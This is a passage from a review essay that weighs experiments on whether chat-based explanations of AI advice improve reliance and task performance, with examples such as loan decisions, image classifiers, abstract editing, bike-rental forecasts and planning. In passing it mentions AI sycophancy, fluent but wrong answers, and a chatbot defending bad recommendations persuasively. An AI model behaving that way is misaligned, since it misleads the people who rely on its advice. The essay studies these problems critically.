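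That account doesn't explain why the agent did worse than the button chat, since both offered the same five methods. The agent's wording may matter. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people mistake polished text from a language model for reliable text, because the models write in the same fluent and often confident way when they are wrong. They also warn about sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. Sycophancy is an unlikely cause here, because a sycophantic agent would have encouraged people to keep their first answers in the loan task and so raised RSR.

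Some users also asked the agent for its own opinion, such as whether the applicant was creditworthy. He and colleagues don't report how often this happened or what GPT-4 replied. If it agreed with the lending model, a user who disagreed faced what looked like two advisers instead of one, which is a different treatment from a fluent explanation. An experiment could separate the effect of fluency from that of a second opinion by giving everyone the same agent and the same results, putting the answers into fixed templates for half the users, and independently varying whether requests for opinions are blocked.

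Fatigue is at least as plausible an explanation. The average session took 22 minutes without explanations, 34 with the dashboard, 45 with the steered chat, 52 with the button chat and 62 with the agent, and RSR fell in the same order. The researchers had set the £4 payment for a 30-minute study, plus 5 pence per correct decision, so the agent's users earned about half the intended hourly rate and had little reason to keep arguing. But more than half of the total fall in RSR came with the dashboard, which added only 12 minutes. Longer sessions also meant more exposure to explanations, so the order doesn't show that tiredness was the cause.

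It should be possible to check for fatigue without a new experiment, because He and colleagues shuffled the loans separately for each participant and have published their data. If people tired, they should have accepted more wrong advice on their last few loans than on their first few. The agent group's confidence in its final decisions rose and then fell over the session. The researchers read this as over-confidence followed by a more realistic view, though fatigue might produce the same curve.

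The chats also required users to view at least two different kinds of explanation per loan, which users found out only when they tried to move on without doing so. He and colleagues mention no such rule for the dashboard. Users who were happy with their own answer therefore still had to view two explanations of why the model disagreed. The rule probably had a small effect at most, because the button chat's RSR was close to the dashboard's. It can't explain the difference between the agent and the button chat, since both had it. Letting half of the chat users skip the explanations would show how much the rule matters.

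### A chat that people checked less often

He and colleagues cited an earlier experiment from the same university as one reason to expect higher trust. In *To Trust or Not To Trust*, Gupta, Basu and colleagues (2022) asked 240 crowd workers to find student housing in Delft, using either a chat or an ordinary web form. Each person did one easy search and one hard one. After taking the requirements, the system recommended a house without explaining why, and the user could submit it or choose another from the full list. Only one house met all the requirements. For half of the participants, the system recommended that house as long as they had entered the requirements correctly. For the other half, it always recommended a wrong one.

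| Interface and system | Trust (out of 5) | Opened the full list | Submitted the right house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, accurate | 3.87 | 38% | 65% |
| Chat, inaccurate | 3.45 | 65% | 42% |
| Web form, accurate | 2.35 | 72% | 63% |
| Web form, inaccurate | 2.37 | 86% | 53% |

People trusted the inaccurate chat far more than the accurate web form. With the inaccurate system, users had to open the list to find a right house, and they didn't open it in 35% of submissions through the chat and 14% through the form. Those who did open it found a right house about equally often (roughly 65% with the chat and 62% with the form). So the chat's lower share of right answers, 42% against 53%, seems to come from people not opening the list. That difference could still be due to chance, but the difference in how often people opened the list is unlikely to be.

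Chat users trusted the accurate version of the system more and checked the inaccurate one much more often. The form's users gave both versions nearly the same trust score, which suggests they were rating the form itself. Gupta and colleagues calculated trust as the average of a 26-item questionnaire about recommender systems that covered things like ease of use and interface quality, and satisfaction from a subset of the same questions. Much of the apparent trust gap may therefore reflect how much users liked the system.

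The loan experiment found no comparable gap in trust between its chats and its dashboard. Perhaps a dashboard full of explanations is a stronger alternative to chat than a web form is, or perhaps the more specific trust questionnaire was less affected by how much people enjoyed the experience. The checking result is more useful for the loan officer because it shows how chat could do harm by leading her to stop opening the file, even if she never says that she trusts it more.

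### Asking a follow-up and giving in anyway

The case for conversation assumes that a person who doubts the AI will ask about it and then judge better. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded what people did when they had doubts. Their 77 participants used a GPT-4 chat to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chat, and they measured over-reliance by how far those errors ended up in, or influenced, the final answers. A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting.

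People who avoided the errors tended to read the task carefully at the start, check the chat's reply and then work more on their own, often editing what they had pasted. People who did not avoid the errors skipped the careful reading, returned to the chat repeatedly and copied whole sections. Some of them hesitated and asked follow-up questions, but these served as requests for reassurance, and the users accepted the false information in the end.

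These are correlations, and Liu and colleagues encouraged reliance by telling people to use the chat and setting time limits they could meet only with its help. The errors were also in the chat's own answers, whereas the loan officer is asking about a separate model's advice. But the study suggests what to look for in the logs of an experiment like the loan study. The 61 agent users typed 1,946 queries, about three per loan. We could learn more about conversation from how many of those queries came from people who disagreed with the AI, and what those people did next, than from the average RSR.

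*Interactive XAI and Appropriate Reliance* (Lomo and Singh, 2025), a short paper presented at the information systems conference ICIS, describes an experiment in which people detect deception with AI advice and get explanations either as static visualisations or through a natural-language dialogue. Lomo and Singh expect the dialogue to help people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice, because it lets them verify claims and think more deliberately. The paper does not report results. The dialogue is both interactive and verbal, while the visualisations are neither, so if people do better with the dialogue, the benefit might come from interactivity alone, and an interactive dashboard might work as well.

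### Making people think before they accept

If explanations mostly add reasons to agree with the AI, one remedy is to ask for reasons on both sides. Tim Miller, who wrote the survey of how people explain things to each other, proposed this approach in 2023 and called it "evaluative AI". The person proposes a decision, and the system provides evidence for and against it. The loan officer would say that she is inclined to approve, and the system would list reasons to approve and reasons not to, without first recommending a decision.

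He and colleagues based their steered chat on this idea, but it did not significantly improve trust or appropriate reliance over the button chat. RSR was 0.26 with the steered chat and 0.23 with the button chat, while RAIR was 0.52 and 0.60, respectively. The researchers infer from the lower RAIR and agreement that steering may have led people to reject some good advice, but those differences are small enough to be due to chance.

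It was also a weak version of Miller's proposal. Users still saw the AI's verdict, and the chat told them what role their chosen features played in the model's explanation of it. For example, a loan officer who named income would learn that the model gave it little weight in this case, which may well have sounded like a correction. She would not learn whether the applicant's income was a good reason to approve the loan. The result counts against this design but doesn't show whether a system that withholds its verdict would do better.

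Cognitive forcing has better evidence behind it, though that evidence doesn't come from explanation chats. Cognitive forcing designs make people engage with a problem before they can accept the AI's advice, for instance by having them wait for it, ask for it or decide first. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found in 2021 that such designs reduced over-reliance on AI advice that came with explanations. Liu and colleagues note that forcing people to think takes more effort and may make them reject good advice too.

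Everyone in the loan experiment decided before seeing the advice, which is a mild form of cognitive forcing, and over-reliance was still high. No group saw the advice straight away, so we can't tell whether over-reliance would have been higher without this step. The forcing also came before the explanations. A chat could apply it later, when the officer is about to switch to the model's advice, by asking her to name something that would make that advice wrong for this applicant. He and colleagues recommend combining evaluative chat with cognitive forcing, but they have not tested the combination.

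Another option is to tell people what the AI or its explanations cannot do. In work by Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin, cited by He and colleagues, a short tutorial on an AI system's limitations reduced over-reliance. Xuan and colleagues' results suggest that a chat can give such warnings when they are relevant, since 77.5% of the questions people asked went beyond what the explanation on the screen could answer. People whose chat pointed out a SHAP chart's limits without offering anything else also rated the chart as less detailed, which suggests that the warnings made them feel less fully informed. The study did not include decisions with AI advice, so it is unknown whether such warnings would stop people from accepting bad recommendations.

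These interventions annoy people if they come up on every loan. Liu and colleagues suggest triggering them only when someone skips the file or accepts an answer moments after doubting it. They identified these warning signs after the fact and have not yet built a system that acts on them. A system for loan officers would also have to distinguish carelessness from experience, since an officer who has read thousands of files may skim one because she already knows what to look for.

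## Do people do their task better with conversational explanations?

In the loan experiment, chat did not significantly improve people's decisions, but they had no information about the applicants beyond what the model had. Chat might help more when people can use their own skill or common sense. In four other experiments, people did tasks of this kind: choosing between models, rewriting scientific abstracts, forecasting bike rentals and planning a family's afternoon.

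Work here doesn't include answering quiz questions about a model, although Nguyen and colleagues call that "task performance".

### Picking the best of three models

Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, asked 60 people from 19 academic disciplines to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers. All three models gave the same label to each of five pictures, so participants had to choose using explanations that marked the parts of a picture each model had relied on. For instance, a model that recognised a fish by its head and tail was a better choice than one that used only the head, because it would probably still be right if something hid the head. On a large set of test pictures, the three models were right 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5% of the time.

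Half the participants saw explanations from LIME, which highlights the most important regions of a picture, and half saw explanations from Grad-CAM, which lays a coloured heat map over it. Everyone took the test, typed questions about an explanation of a different picture, then took the same test again. They thought they were talking to an automated system, but an expert on explanation methods wrote the replies.

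| | LIME, before | LIME, after | Grad-CAM, before | Grad-CAM, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices of model | 38% | 53% | 82% | 92% |
| Own rating of understanding (1 to 7) | 4.03 | 5.30 | 4.17 | 5.43 |
| Trust in the explanation method (1 to 7) | 4.15 | 4.92 | 4.40 | 5.19 |

All six increases were statistically significant. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, so people given LIME explanations started close to chance and finished well above it, though they still chose wrongly almost half the time.

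The Grad-CAM results show that performance on this task depends only loosely on understanding. People chose correctly 82% of the time before anyone explained anything to them, yet they rated their own understanding barely above the middle of the scale. Several thought the heat map showed real heat, and one asked how the system could measure the temperature of an animal in a photograph. Someone with that belief could still do well on the test by choosing the model whose warm colours covered the animal.

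The trust scores also need careful interpretation, because they measure trust in the explanation method, and Zhang and colleagues did not examine whether that trust was justified. They had also picked pictures on which the more accurate model gave the more sensible explanation. They point out that this isn't always so, since a weaker model can happen to match human intuition better. With such pictures, the same conversation might have made people more confident in the wrong model.

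An expert can answer almost any question, so the result shows what a good conversation can do, but a machine may not do as well. Of the 397 questions that the researchers collected, only 42 called for a new explanation and 16 were about how to read the picture. The other 339 were about background, such as what a deep learning model is, how accurate this one was or how LIME works. A chat system that can only run explanation methods could not have answered most of them.

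The 2023 preprint doesn't report a group that took the test twice without a conversation in between, so some of the gain could have come from seeing the same pictures again.

### Replacing the expert with a machine

Two years later the group replaced the expert with a machine and added the missing comparison. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, had only the 60 recorded conversations, too few to train a model. So they had LLaVA-1.5, a model that handles both pictures and text, write 2,000 practice conversations about explanations, with a penalty on words it had already used to keep the conversations from all sounding alike. A second model then looked for false answers. The researchers deleted the ones it flagged, trained LLaVA-1.5 on the rest and repeated the cycle with the improved model, five times in all. They named the result EMCEE. The filter classified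 only 79.5% of test sentences correctly as true or false.

They then randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20. One group talked to EMCEE and another to the original LLaVA-1.5, while the third spent 15 minutes alone with the explanation and a short description of it. The test was the same kind as before, with four explanation methods instead of two. These are the averages across the four methods:

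| Group | Correct choices, before | Correct choices, after | Trust, before (1 to 7) | Trust, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading alone | 45% | 47% | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Original LLaVA-1.5 | 46% | 54% | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| EMCEE | 46% | 67% | 4.1 | 5.0 |

The groups differed significantly in how much their choices improved (p = 0.007). Looking at the pictures a second time improved choices by only about two percentage points, so it probably explains little of the gain in the earlier experiment. EMCEE's users improved by 16 points with LIME and 12 with Grad-CAM, about as much as the human expert's users had. This comparison is rough because only five people used each combination of chat and explanation method.

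The largest gain was with SHAP, from 48% to 80%. With a fourth method, Integrated Gradients, EMCEE's users went from 20%, worse than guessing, to 44%. Those explanations seem to have misled people until somebody told them what to look for.

People improved even though some of what they were told was false. Three annotators checked 30 of EMCEE's replies and judged about one in six to be factually wrong, compared with more than one in four for the original model. Such errors may do little harm when the task only requires a rough idea of what a good explanation looks like, but they would do more harm to a loan officer asking about one applicant.

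This is good evidence that a machine can help people use explanations they would otherwise struggle with. But EMCEE's users got a good deal of extra information as well as a conversation, while the readers got little of either. A page of answers to the most common questions might have helped the readers just as much.

### Rewriting an abstract

Shen and colleagues built ConvXAI, a chat that explains automated feedback on scientific abstracts. It allows a closer comparison because they tested it against an interface with the same ten kinds of explanation. Two AI models give the feedback. One checks whether the sentences follow a typical order for the chosen conference (background, purpose, method, findings), and the other scores the style of each sentence. The other interface puts all the explanations on one screen, behind buttons that show or hide them. The chat also let writers adjust the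 explanations more, so conversation wasn't the only difference between the two interfaces.

In the first task, 13 people tried both interfaces, nearly all with an abstract of their own. They rated the chat higher than the single screen for helping them understand the AI's comments (4.07 out of 5, against 3.69) and improve their writing (4.00 against 3.53). Nine preferred the chat overall, and nine felt overwhelmed by the single screen. One person said the chat slowed things down and gave them time to think about what they wanted explained.

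Only three of the 13 edited their abstracts. The other ten rated improved writing based on help they expected.

The second task did produce some writing. Eight of the 13 people from the first task came back for it, so the "21 users" in the paper's abstract counts them twice. Each participant rewrote the abstracts of two recent papers by other researchers, one with each interface, and a second participant rewrote the same two with the interfaces swapped. Shen and colleagues scored the resulting eight abstracts per interface with the grammar checker Grammarly, ConvXAI's own two models and the help of a professional editor.

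| Measure | Chat | Single screen |
|---|---|---|
| Writers' rating of the help with their writing overall (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| Drafts submitted to the AI for checking | 10.75 | 5.38 |
| Grammarly score (1 to 100) | 86.6 | 85.1 |
| ConvXAI's own style score (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.05 |
| ConvXAI's own structure score (1 to 5) | 4.31 | 4.75 |
| Editor's rating of quality (1 to 10) | 6.38 | 6.50 |
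| Editor's rating of structure (1 to 10) | 6.63 | 6.63 |

The writers rated the chat a full point higher, but the editor saw no benefit. The editor had given the original abstracts 6.5 for both quality and structure, and neither interface changed those scores by more than a fraction of a point. Eight abstracts are too few to detect a modest improvement, though, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that one editor could hardly be an expert in all the papers' fields.

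Shen and colleagues count the extra drafts and the larger number of changes people made with the chat as higher productivity. I would normally want to see better abstracts before calling this productivity, since writing twice as many drafts for the same result is more work.

The advice itself was a more serious problem, because ConvXAI's scores had almost no relation to the editor's (correlations of −0.03 for quality and −0.12 for structure). A writer who understood all of the AI's comments and acted on them would have raised ConvXAI's scores but not the editor's. Likewise, understanding a loan model's explanations wouldn't help a loan officer choose borrowers if the model couldn't tell good borrowers from bad ones.

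It is also unclear how much of the help came from explanation. In the second task, seven of the eight writers relied most on counterfactuals, which in ConvXAI are new versions of the writer's sentence generated by GPT-3. Even if the abstracts had improved, the cause might have been GPT-3's editing rather than the writers' better understanding of the AI.

### Forecasting with a model that gets the wind wrong

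A forecast is easier to score than an abstract. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, 42 people with experience of making decisions at work predicted how many bikes customers would rent in a given hour. They knew the weather, the season, the time and the type of day, and they saw a model's forecast. They also saw a curve for each feature that showed how much that feature raised or lowered the forecast.

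The researchers had deliberately made the model worse by training it on only part of the data. This raised its average error from about 80 rentals to about 130, and some of its curves stopped making sense, including one that predicted more rentals in high winds.

The experiment needed a model that people could beat. If the model were better than people in every kind of case, a chat could improve their forecasts only by making them copy it more. A flaw that common sense can catch gives them a way to do better than copying. Suppose the model predicts 400 rentals for a stormy evening and the true number is 260. Someone who copies the forecast is off by 140. Someone who has noticed the model's odd wind curve and cuts the forecast to 280 is off by 20. She also has to leave the model's good forecasts alone, or her errors on calm days will cancel out the improvement.

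Participants first practised on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly. After each forecast, they learned how far off they and the model had been. During practice, one group could get help from a chat built on an OpenAI language model that could query the forecasting model, and the other from a fixed set of written questions and answers about how to read the curves. Everyone then made forecasts for new cases, without feedback or help, for a bonus of up to £8. Finally, they took a quiz on how the model behaves and where it goes wrong.

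| | Chat | Written answers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 (model alone) |
| Quiz: how the model behaves | 50% | 47% | 20% (guessing) |
| Quiz: where the model goes wrong | 34% | 31% | 17% (guessing) |

Together, the participants had an average error of 99.3 and clearly beat the model. The two groups did not differ significantly on any measure.

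The data don't rule out a useful advantage for either kind of help, although the researchers argue that a much larger sample would be unlikely to change the result because the difference was so small. A rough calculation from the reported test statistic puts the true difference anywhere between about 10 rentals in the chat's favour and about 15 against it. Either figure would be large compared with the 21 rentals by which participants beat the model.

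Participants also made only modest use of the help, although they spent an average of 74 minutes on the study. Unlike the chat users in the loan experiment, they didn't have to look at any explanations before moving on. The result is therefore better evidence about the effect of offering a chat than about the effect of using one. Participants may have found the curves clear enough without help, or they may not have known what to ask.

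The design can't show why people beat the model. Both groups had the curves, the model's forecasts and 16 rounds of feedback, and everyone knew that few people cycle in a storm. Any of these could account for the gain. Measuring what the explanations added would have required a group without the curves. People found the faulty range only about a third of the time in the quiz, which gives some reason to doubt that they had studied the model's faults closely. They may just have learned from the feedback to correct forecasts that looked too high or too low.

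The researchers also chose half the practice cases because the model did badly on them, and the scored cases were similar. A model that fails so often is easier to outperform than one in ordinary use, and people may learn to distrust it more than they should.

### Planning a family's afternoon

In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) asked 131 lay people to plan an afternoon for a family with 19 possible goals and too little time for all of them. Each goal was worth points, which represented the family's preferences. The planning program could work out which goals could be achieved together, but it didn't have access to the points and offered no verdict for participants to accept or reject.

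A small version of the task shows how the explanations worked. Suppose the goals are to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match clash. If the participant asks why the plan is impossible, the program finds the smallest set of goals that can't all be met, here dinner and the match. If she asks how to fix it, the program finds the smallest set of goals to drop, here either dinner or the match. If the match is worth 3 points, dinner 2 and shopping 1, she should drop dinner and score 4. The full task had 224 such clashes and 313 such fixes, and participants had 15 minutes.

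One group of 66 people used a chat based on the language model GPT-4.1-mini. It suggested questions, accepted typed ones and worded the answers itself. The other 65 people chose from a fixed list of questions and got answers from templates. These answers also appeared in a chat-style window, so the interface was much like the button chat in the loan experiment, although Fouilhé and colleagues describe it as a more traditional graphical interface. The comparison mostly tests what a language model adds to fixed questions and answers, and is weak evidence on how chat compares with dashboards.

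| | Language-model chat | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Average best score (maximum 27) | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| People who reached the maximum | 10 of 66 | 9 of 65 |
| Average time | 13.9 minutes | 14.0 minutes |
| Questions asked per person | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in scores was not significant. This null result is more informative than the one for bike rentals because the groups were larger. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the chat's true advantage is unlikely to be more than about two points out of 27.

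People rated the chat significantly higher than the templates for helping them improve their plans and for making the task less difficult. This may be because they got more information from each question. One popular question the chat suggested was whether any other goal would fit, which made the program check every unused goal at once. If each check counts as one answer, chat users received about 42 answers each, nearly twice as many as the template group, from half as many questions. The extra information saved them effort but didn't noticeably raise their scores.

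In the chat group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33). The template group showed no such link. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that the chat helps people who engage with it. But participants chose how much to ask, so those who badly wanted the bonus or were good at puzzles may have both asked more and scored higher, even if the answers made no difference. The number of questions also varied far more in the template group, perhaps because some people clicked through the whole list, which could have hidden a similar link there.

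The averages also make it less likely that the chat caused the higher scores of people who asked many questions. If it had, the chat group should have scored higher overall, unless the chat also lowered the scores of people who asked few. Typing may help some people and hinder others, but a simpler explanation is that keen or able participants asked more questions. Randomly assigning people to ask few or many questions would distinguish between these explanations.

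Everyone in the study received explanations, because an earlier experiment had found explanations of this kind more effective than none. The study used only one planning problem. Fouilhé and colleagues expect experts to ask harder questions and so gain more from a language model, which is plausible but untested.

### Better than either alone?

Researchers can credit conversation with complementary performance only if the person and AI together do better than the person alone, the AI alone, and the same pair without conversation. None of the four experiments made all three comparisons.

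The bike forecasts come closest to showing that people and a model do better together than either does alone, since people using the model clearly beat the model. But nobody made forecasts without it, so we can't tell whether it helped them. If people's average error would have been 90 on their own, the spoiled model made their forecasts worse. If it would have been 130, the pairs did better than either people or the model alone, but they did just as well with a page of written answers as with a chat.

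The planning task required the person and the program to work together only because the researchers didn't give the program the points. With the points, it could have compared all 313 ways out and found the 27-point plan, while the participants averaged less than 21. Real parents can't easily put a number on each of their preferences, which is a good reason to keep them involved, but these participants were given the numbers.

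The editor sees no sign in the abstracts of a gain over the original authors' work. Conversation made the clearest difference when people chose between image models. In that task, however, no AI made a choice that people could have beaten, and the people who did worse had nobody to ask questions during their 15 minutes.

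## Why is there still so little evidence?

In early 2025, He and colleagues called conversational explanation an "under-explored research topic that requires more empirical studies". Researchers have run more since. Six studies from 2026 involved more than 500 people in total and covered energy forecasts, heart disease, diabetes, credit, bike rentals and planning a family's afternoon. However, 316 of those people were in Xuan and colleagues' test of the Explanation Navigator, and the two smallest studies had only eight participants between them.

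None of the six measured whether chat helps people accept an AI's right advice and reject its wrong advice. The loan study appears to be the only finished experiment that compares explanations in a chat with a dashboard on that question, so the description still fits research on reliance in late 2026. Among newer papers, *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* similarly calls the evidence on objective performance limited, and *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* notes that researchers have typically tested healthcare chats without comparing them to the dashboards they are meant to replace.

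Few studies compare a conversation with another way of getting the same explanations and measure what people then do. User studies of AI explanations in general are not especially rare. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025) reviews 65 of them. *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* covers 48 in which the explanations were interactive in some way, and finds the evidence of benefits unclear.

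### Fifteen systems, one objective test

Mindlin, Beer and colleagues (2025) provide the fullest survey of the early systems in *Beyond one-shot explanations*. They searched three databases in February 2023, found 1,339 records and kept 15 papers on explaining AI systems through dialogue. Almost every paper had its own use case, and most of these were toy problems, such as predicting who survived the *Titanic*.

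The review describes user evaluations of six of the 15. Most relied on questionnaires or observation. One team analysed 621 conversations to see what people ask about a model. Another gave 35 people a planning assistant and found that 32 asked for explanations. A third team found that people preferred text explanations to graphical ones, which is the closest any of the six came to comparing a chat with a dashboard.

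Only one study, by Elizabeth Sklar and Mohammad Azhar in 2018, measured performance on a task. People played a treasure-hunt game with a robot that could explain its choices when asked. The explanations did not significantly improve their performance, and fewer than a third of the players felt the need to ask for one. Mindlin and colleagues point out that this lack of benefit was apparent only because the study measured performance objectively.

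The review came out two years after its literature search, so it describes the field just before capable language models changed it. None of the 15 systems it covers could write its own answers, and TalkToModel and ConvXAI are not among them. Dimitry Mindlin, the review's first author, has since helped fill the gap it describes. He also led the experiment with Robrecht and colleagues that tested what people could predict about a model once they no longer had the explanations.

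### Building the chat used up the effort

Until about 2023, researchers who wanted to study these conversations first had to build a chat system that could hold one. The *Titanic* chat learned to recognise 40 types of request from 874 example sentences, and adapting it to another dataset would have meant defining new types. A team working on hotel recommendations collected 1,806 questions from users. General-purpose language models were not yet good enough to do this work, so Slack and colleagues had to train a translator for each dataset.

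That obstacle is mostly gone, because tool-calling systems like the Explainability Assistant don't need this training. The difficulty of building a chat system therefore explains the shortage of experiments before 2023 much better than the shortage now.

It also shaped what researchers published. A paper that presents a new system has to show that the system works, but a fair comparison requires a second system. In the review, one team's chat for IT staff asked three two-option questions, then invited comments. The staff were fairly positive but wanted more flexibility than accepting or rejecting suggestions. Without a comparison, nobody can tell whether they would have liked a page with the same content as much. Another team planned to test its credit-scoring assistant on conference visitors, but the paper that the reviewers found contains no results.

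Recorded conversations are scarce too. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues knew of only one dataset of conversations about AI explanations, the 60 conversations from their own earlier experiment with a human expert. Two larger collections could count under a broader definition. The 621 *Titanic* conversations are also about a model, but the replies came from templates, so they show what people ask but not how a good explainer would answer. The 398 dialogues that Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2018) analysed in *Towards a Grounded Dialog Model for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* are mostly between people, on other subjects.

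Zhang and colleagues had so few real conversations to learn from that they trained their chat system on conversations written by a language model. They then compared its replies with the experts' replies in the 60 real conversations. The trained system scored 81.6% higher than the original model on BLEU, a standard measure of word overlap. Their separate test with 60 people matters more, because a reply can resemble an expert's without helping anyone. Current models can hold this kind of conversation without special training, but researchers still have few examples from which to learn which answers help.

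### Ratings are cheap and decisions are expensive

Reliance is harder to measure than satisfaction. Asking people whether they liked a chat takes a minute or two. In the heart-disease study, for example, participants rated each interface on five statements. To measure reliance, researchers need cases with known answers, an AI that makes known mistakes, and a record of each person's judgement before they see the advice. Even then, most decisions don't count towards the measure, which is why the loan study's RSR is based on so few cases per person.

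Participant fees are a smaller obstacle than they seem, at least for studies with online workers. The bike-rental study paid a base of £7.46 plus a bonus, and at those rates 350 people would cost between about £2,600 and £5,400. Professionals are harder to recruit and to supervise remotely. The heart-disease study offered people with healthcare backgrounds a €25 gift card and still had to discard half the responses.

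Participants may also make little use of the help being tested, as in the treasure hunt and the bike-rental study. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* suggests that people may have had too little incentive to explore, or that the task may have been too easy to prompt questions. Requiring people to look at explanations, as the loan study did, guarantees some use, but it doesn't show what they would do with a chat they could ignore.

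### The model is out of date when the paper appears

A controlled study can take a year or more to run, analyse and publish. Language models change faster than that, so a reader can always object that a newer model would have done better. A 2025 study by He and colleagues used GPT-4. The 2026 heart-disease study used GPT-5.5 only to help check test questions and did not test it.

Even in a new study, participants may not get the best model. In the heart-disease benchmark, Gemma 4 Mixture of Experts had the best overall score and correctly handled 13 of the 15 requests that conflicted with the earlier conversation. For practical reasons, the user study used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which got nearly all of those requests wrong.

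How much this matters depends on why a chat fails. If people get wrong answers because the chat misinterprets their questions, a newer model should help, as it did when Nguyen and colleagues replaced the language-handling part of TalkToModel. If the explanations contain no sign that the AI's advice is wrong, a better model will only describe the same SHAP chart more fluently. The results with GPT-4 are therefore less outdated than the model, although nobody has repeated the experiment with a newer one.

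### What a small study can miss

Several experiments found no significant difference between chat and the alternative. Whether that means there is no difference depends largely on how many people took part.

Researchers often plan for 80% power, which means that if a difference of a given size exists, the study has an 80% chance of detecting it. They express the size as *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. For two separate groups of *n* people each and the usual two-sided test at the 5% level,

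n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because *d* is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. With the stricter 1.25% threshold that He and colleagues used, the 1.96 becomes about 2.50.

| People per group | Detectable difference (*d*), 5% threshold | Detectable difference (*d*), 1.25% threshold |
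|---|---|---|
| 21 (bike rentals, if the groups were equal) | 0.86 | 1.03 |
| 61 (loans) | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 175 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

In the loan study, the standard deviation of people's accuracy was about one loan in ten, so a *d* of 0.5 is about half a loan. With 61 people per group, the study could reliably detect an improvement of that size or larger. The observed difference between the dashboard and the button chat was about a fifth of a loan (65% against 67%). If that is the true difference, a study of this size would find it significant at the 5% level less than one time in five. Detecting it reliably would take about 430 people per group.

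A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that accuracy with the button chat could be anywhere from about 2 percentage points lower to 6 points higher than with the dashboard. A bank deciding thousands of loans might care about a difference of 2 points, or one loan in 50, so the null result on accuracy doesn't show that chat is useless.

The result on over-reliance is more informative. The same kind of calculation puts the chat's effect on RSR between a fall of about 0.21 and a rise of about 0.09. RSR was 0.57 among people who saw no explanations and 0.29 among those who used the dashboard. To reverse the drop that came with explanations, the chat would have had to raise RSR by 0.28, which is far outside the range. The calculation allows for chance in who took part, but not in the choice of loans.

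The bike-rental study is much less conclusive. With 21 people per group, the small difference it observed is a poor guide to the true one. If chat really improved forecasts by 0.3 standard deviations, a study of this size would have about a one-in-six chance of detecting the improvement, and the same chance of finding that the chat group did worse. The paper presents the study as a preliminary trial of the design, which is a reasonable use of a sample this small.

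Low use of the chat makes the problem worse. Suppose a chat improves results by 0.5 standard deviations for the people who use it, but only a third of them do. The average improvement across the group is then about 0.17, and detecting it would take around 565 people per group, instead of the 63 needed if everyone used the chat.

Small studies can also exaggerate success. With 20 people per group, a simple comparison between two groups reaches significance only if the observed difference is at least about 0.6 standard deviations. If the true benefit is half that, any study that finds a significant benefit will overstate it at least twofold. The gains Zhang and colleagues found with groups of 20 may well be real, but they will probably be smaller in a larger replication.

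### How findings change when other papers cite them

Someone who reads only the introductions of new papers can also overestimate the evidence. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel and colleagues credit the loan study with early evidence that conversation improves user satisfaction and reduces the time people need to find information. The loan study did not report how quickly anyone found a particular fact. Its sessions took longer with all three chats than with the dashboard, which, if anything, suggests that conversation does not save time.

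The claim about speed probably comes from TalkToModel, whose users did answer questions faster than dashboard users. Kruschel and colleagues cite TalkToModel, the loan study and the experiment by Mindlin and colleagues for faster answers, better objective understanding and higher trust. The loan study also doesn't support the claim about understanding, since none of its chats did significantly better than the dashboard on the objective measure. Kruschel and colleagues do report its finding on over-reliance correctly.

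He et al. write that TalkToModel "achieved better team performance when collaborating with users", but its users only answered quiz questions about a model, so there was no team performance to measure. In the TalkToModel paper, Slack et al. say they based their measures on earlier work about coordination between people and AI, which may be where the phrase came from.

Zhang and colleagues similarly say that ConvXAI improved productivity and sentence quality in scientific writing, but they don't mention that a professional editor saw no benefit.

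Researchers can also claim more in a paper's discussion than their tests support. He and colleagues found no support for the hypothesis that chat would make reliance more appropriate, yet they write in their discussion that users tended to show "relatively higher trust and appropriate reliance" with chat.

These errors are small and probably honest, but they all make chat look better than it is. A researcher who believes them may conclude that others have already shown that chat speeds up work and improves joint decisions, and move on to building the next system.

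### Conditions nobody has tested

The experiments also cover a narrow range of situations. No published comparison has followed professionals making real decisions with a chat that explains an AI's advice. Healthcare workers and energy specialists have taken part, but they answered questions about a model instead of making real decisions. A loan officer would know more about lending, and sometimes about the applicant, than the online participants in the loan study did. She could use this knowledge to catch the model's mistakes, or be too busy to ask the chat anything.

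No one has followed users for weeks, either. The experiments typically lasted between a few minutes and a little over an hour, which is too short for the novelty of a chat to wear off or for people to learn which of its answers to distrust. A loan officer who used one every day might find two or three questions that reliably expose a bad recommendation, or she might stop asking questions after the first week. She would also have to wait months or years to learn whether the applicants she approved repaid their loans.

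Participants in the experiments lose very little when they make a mistake. In the loan study, a wrong decision lost them a 5 pence bonus, while a bad loan can cost a bank most of the money it lent. High stakes could make people check the AI's advice more carefully, but they could also make people more likely to accept it, since a loan officer who overrules the model and turns out to be wrong has to justify the decision.

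Current language models are also untested on the main concern, over-reliance. The 2026 studies used newer models than GPT-4, but none measured how people respond to right and wrong advice. A more capable chatbot might detect that an applicant's file is unusual and warn the officer about the advice, but it might also defend a bad recommendation more persuasively.

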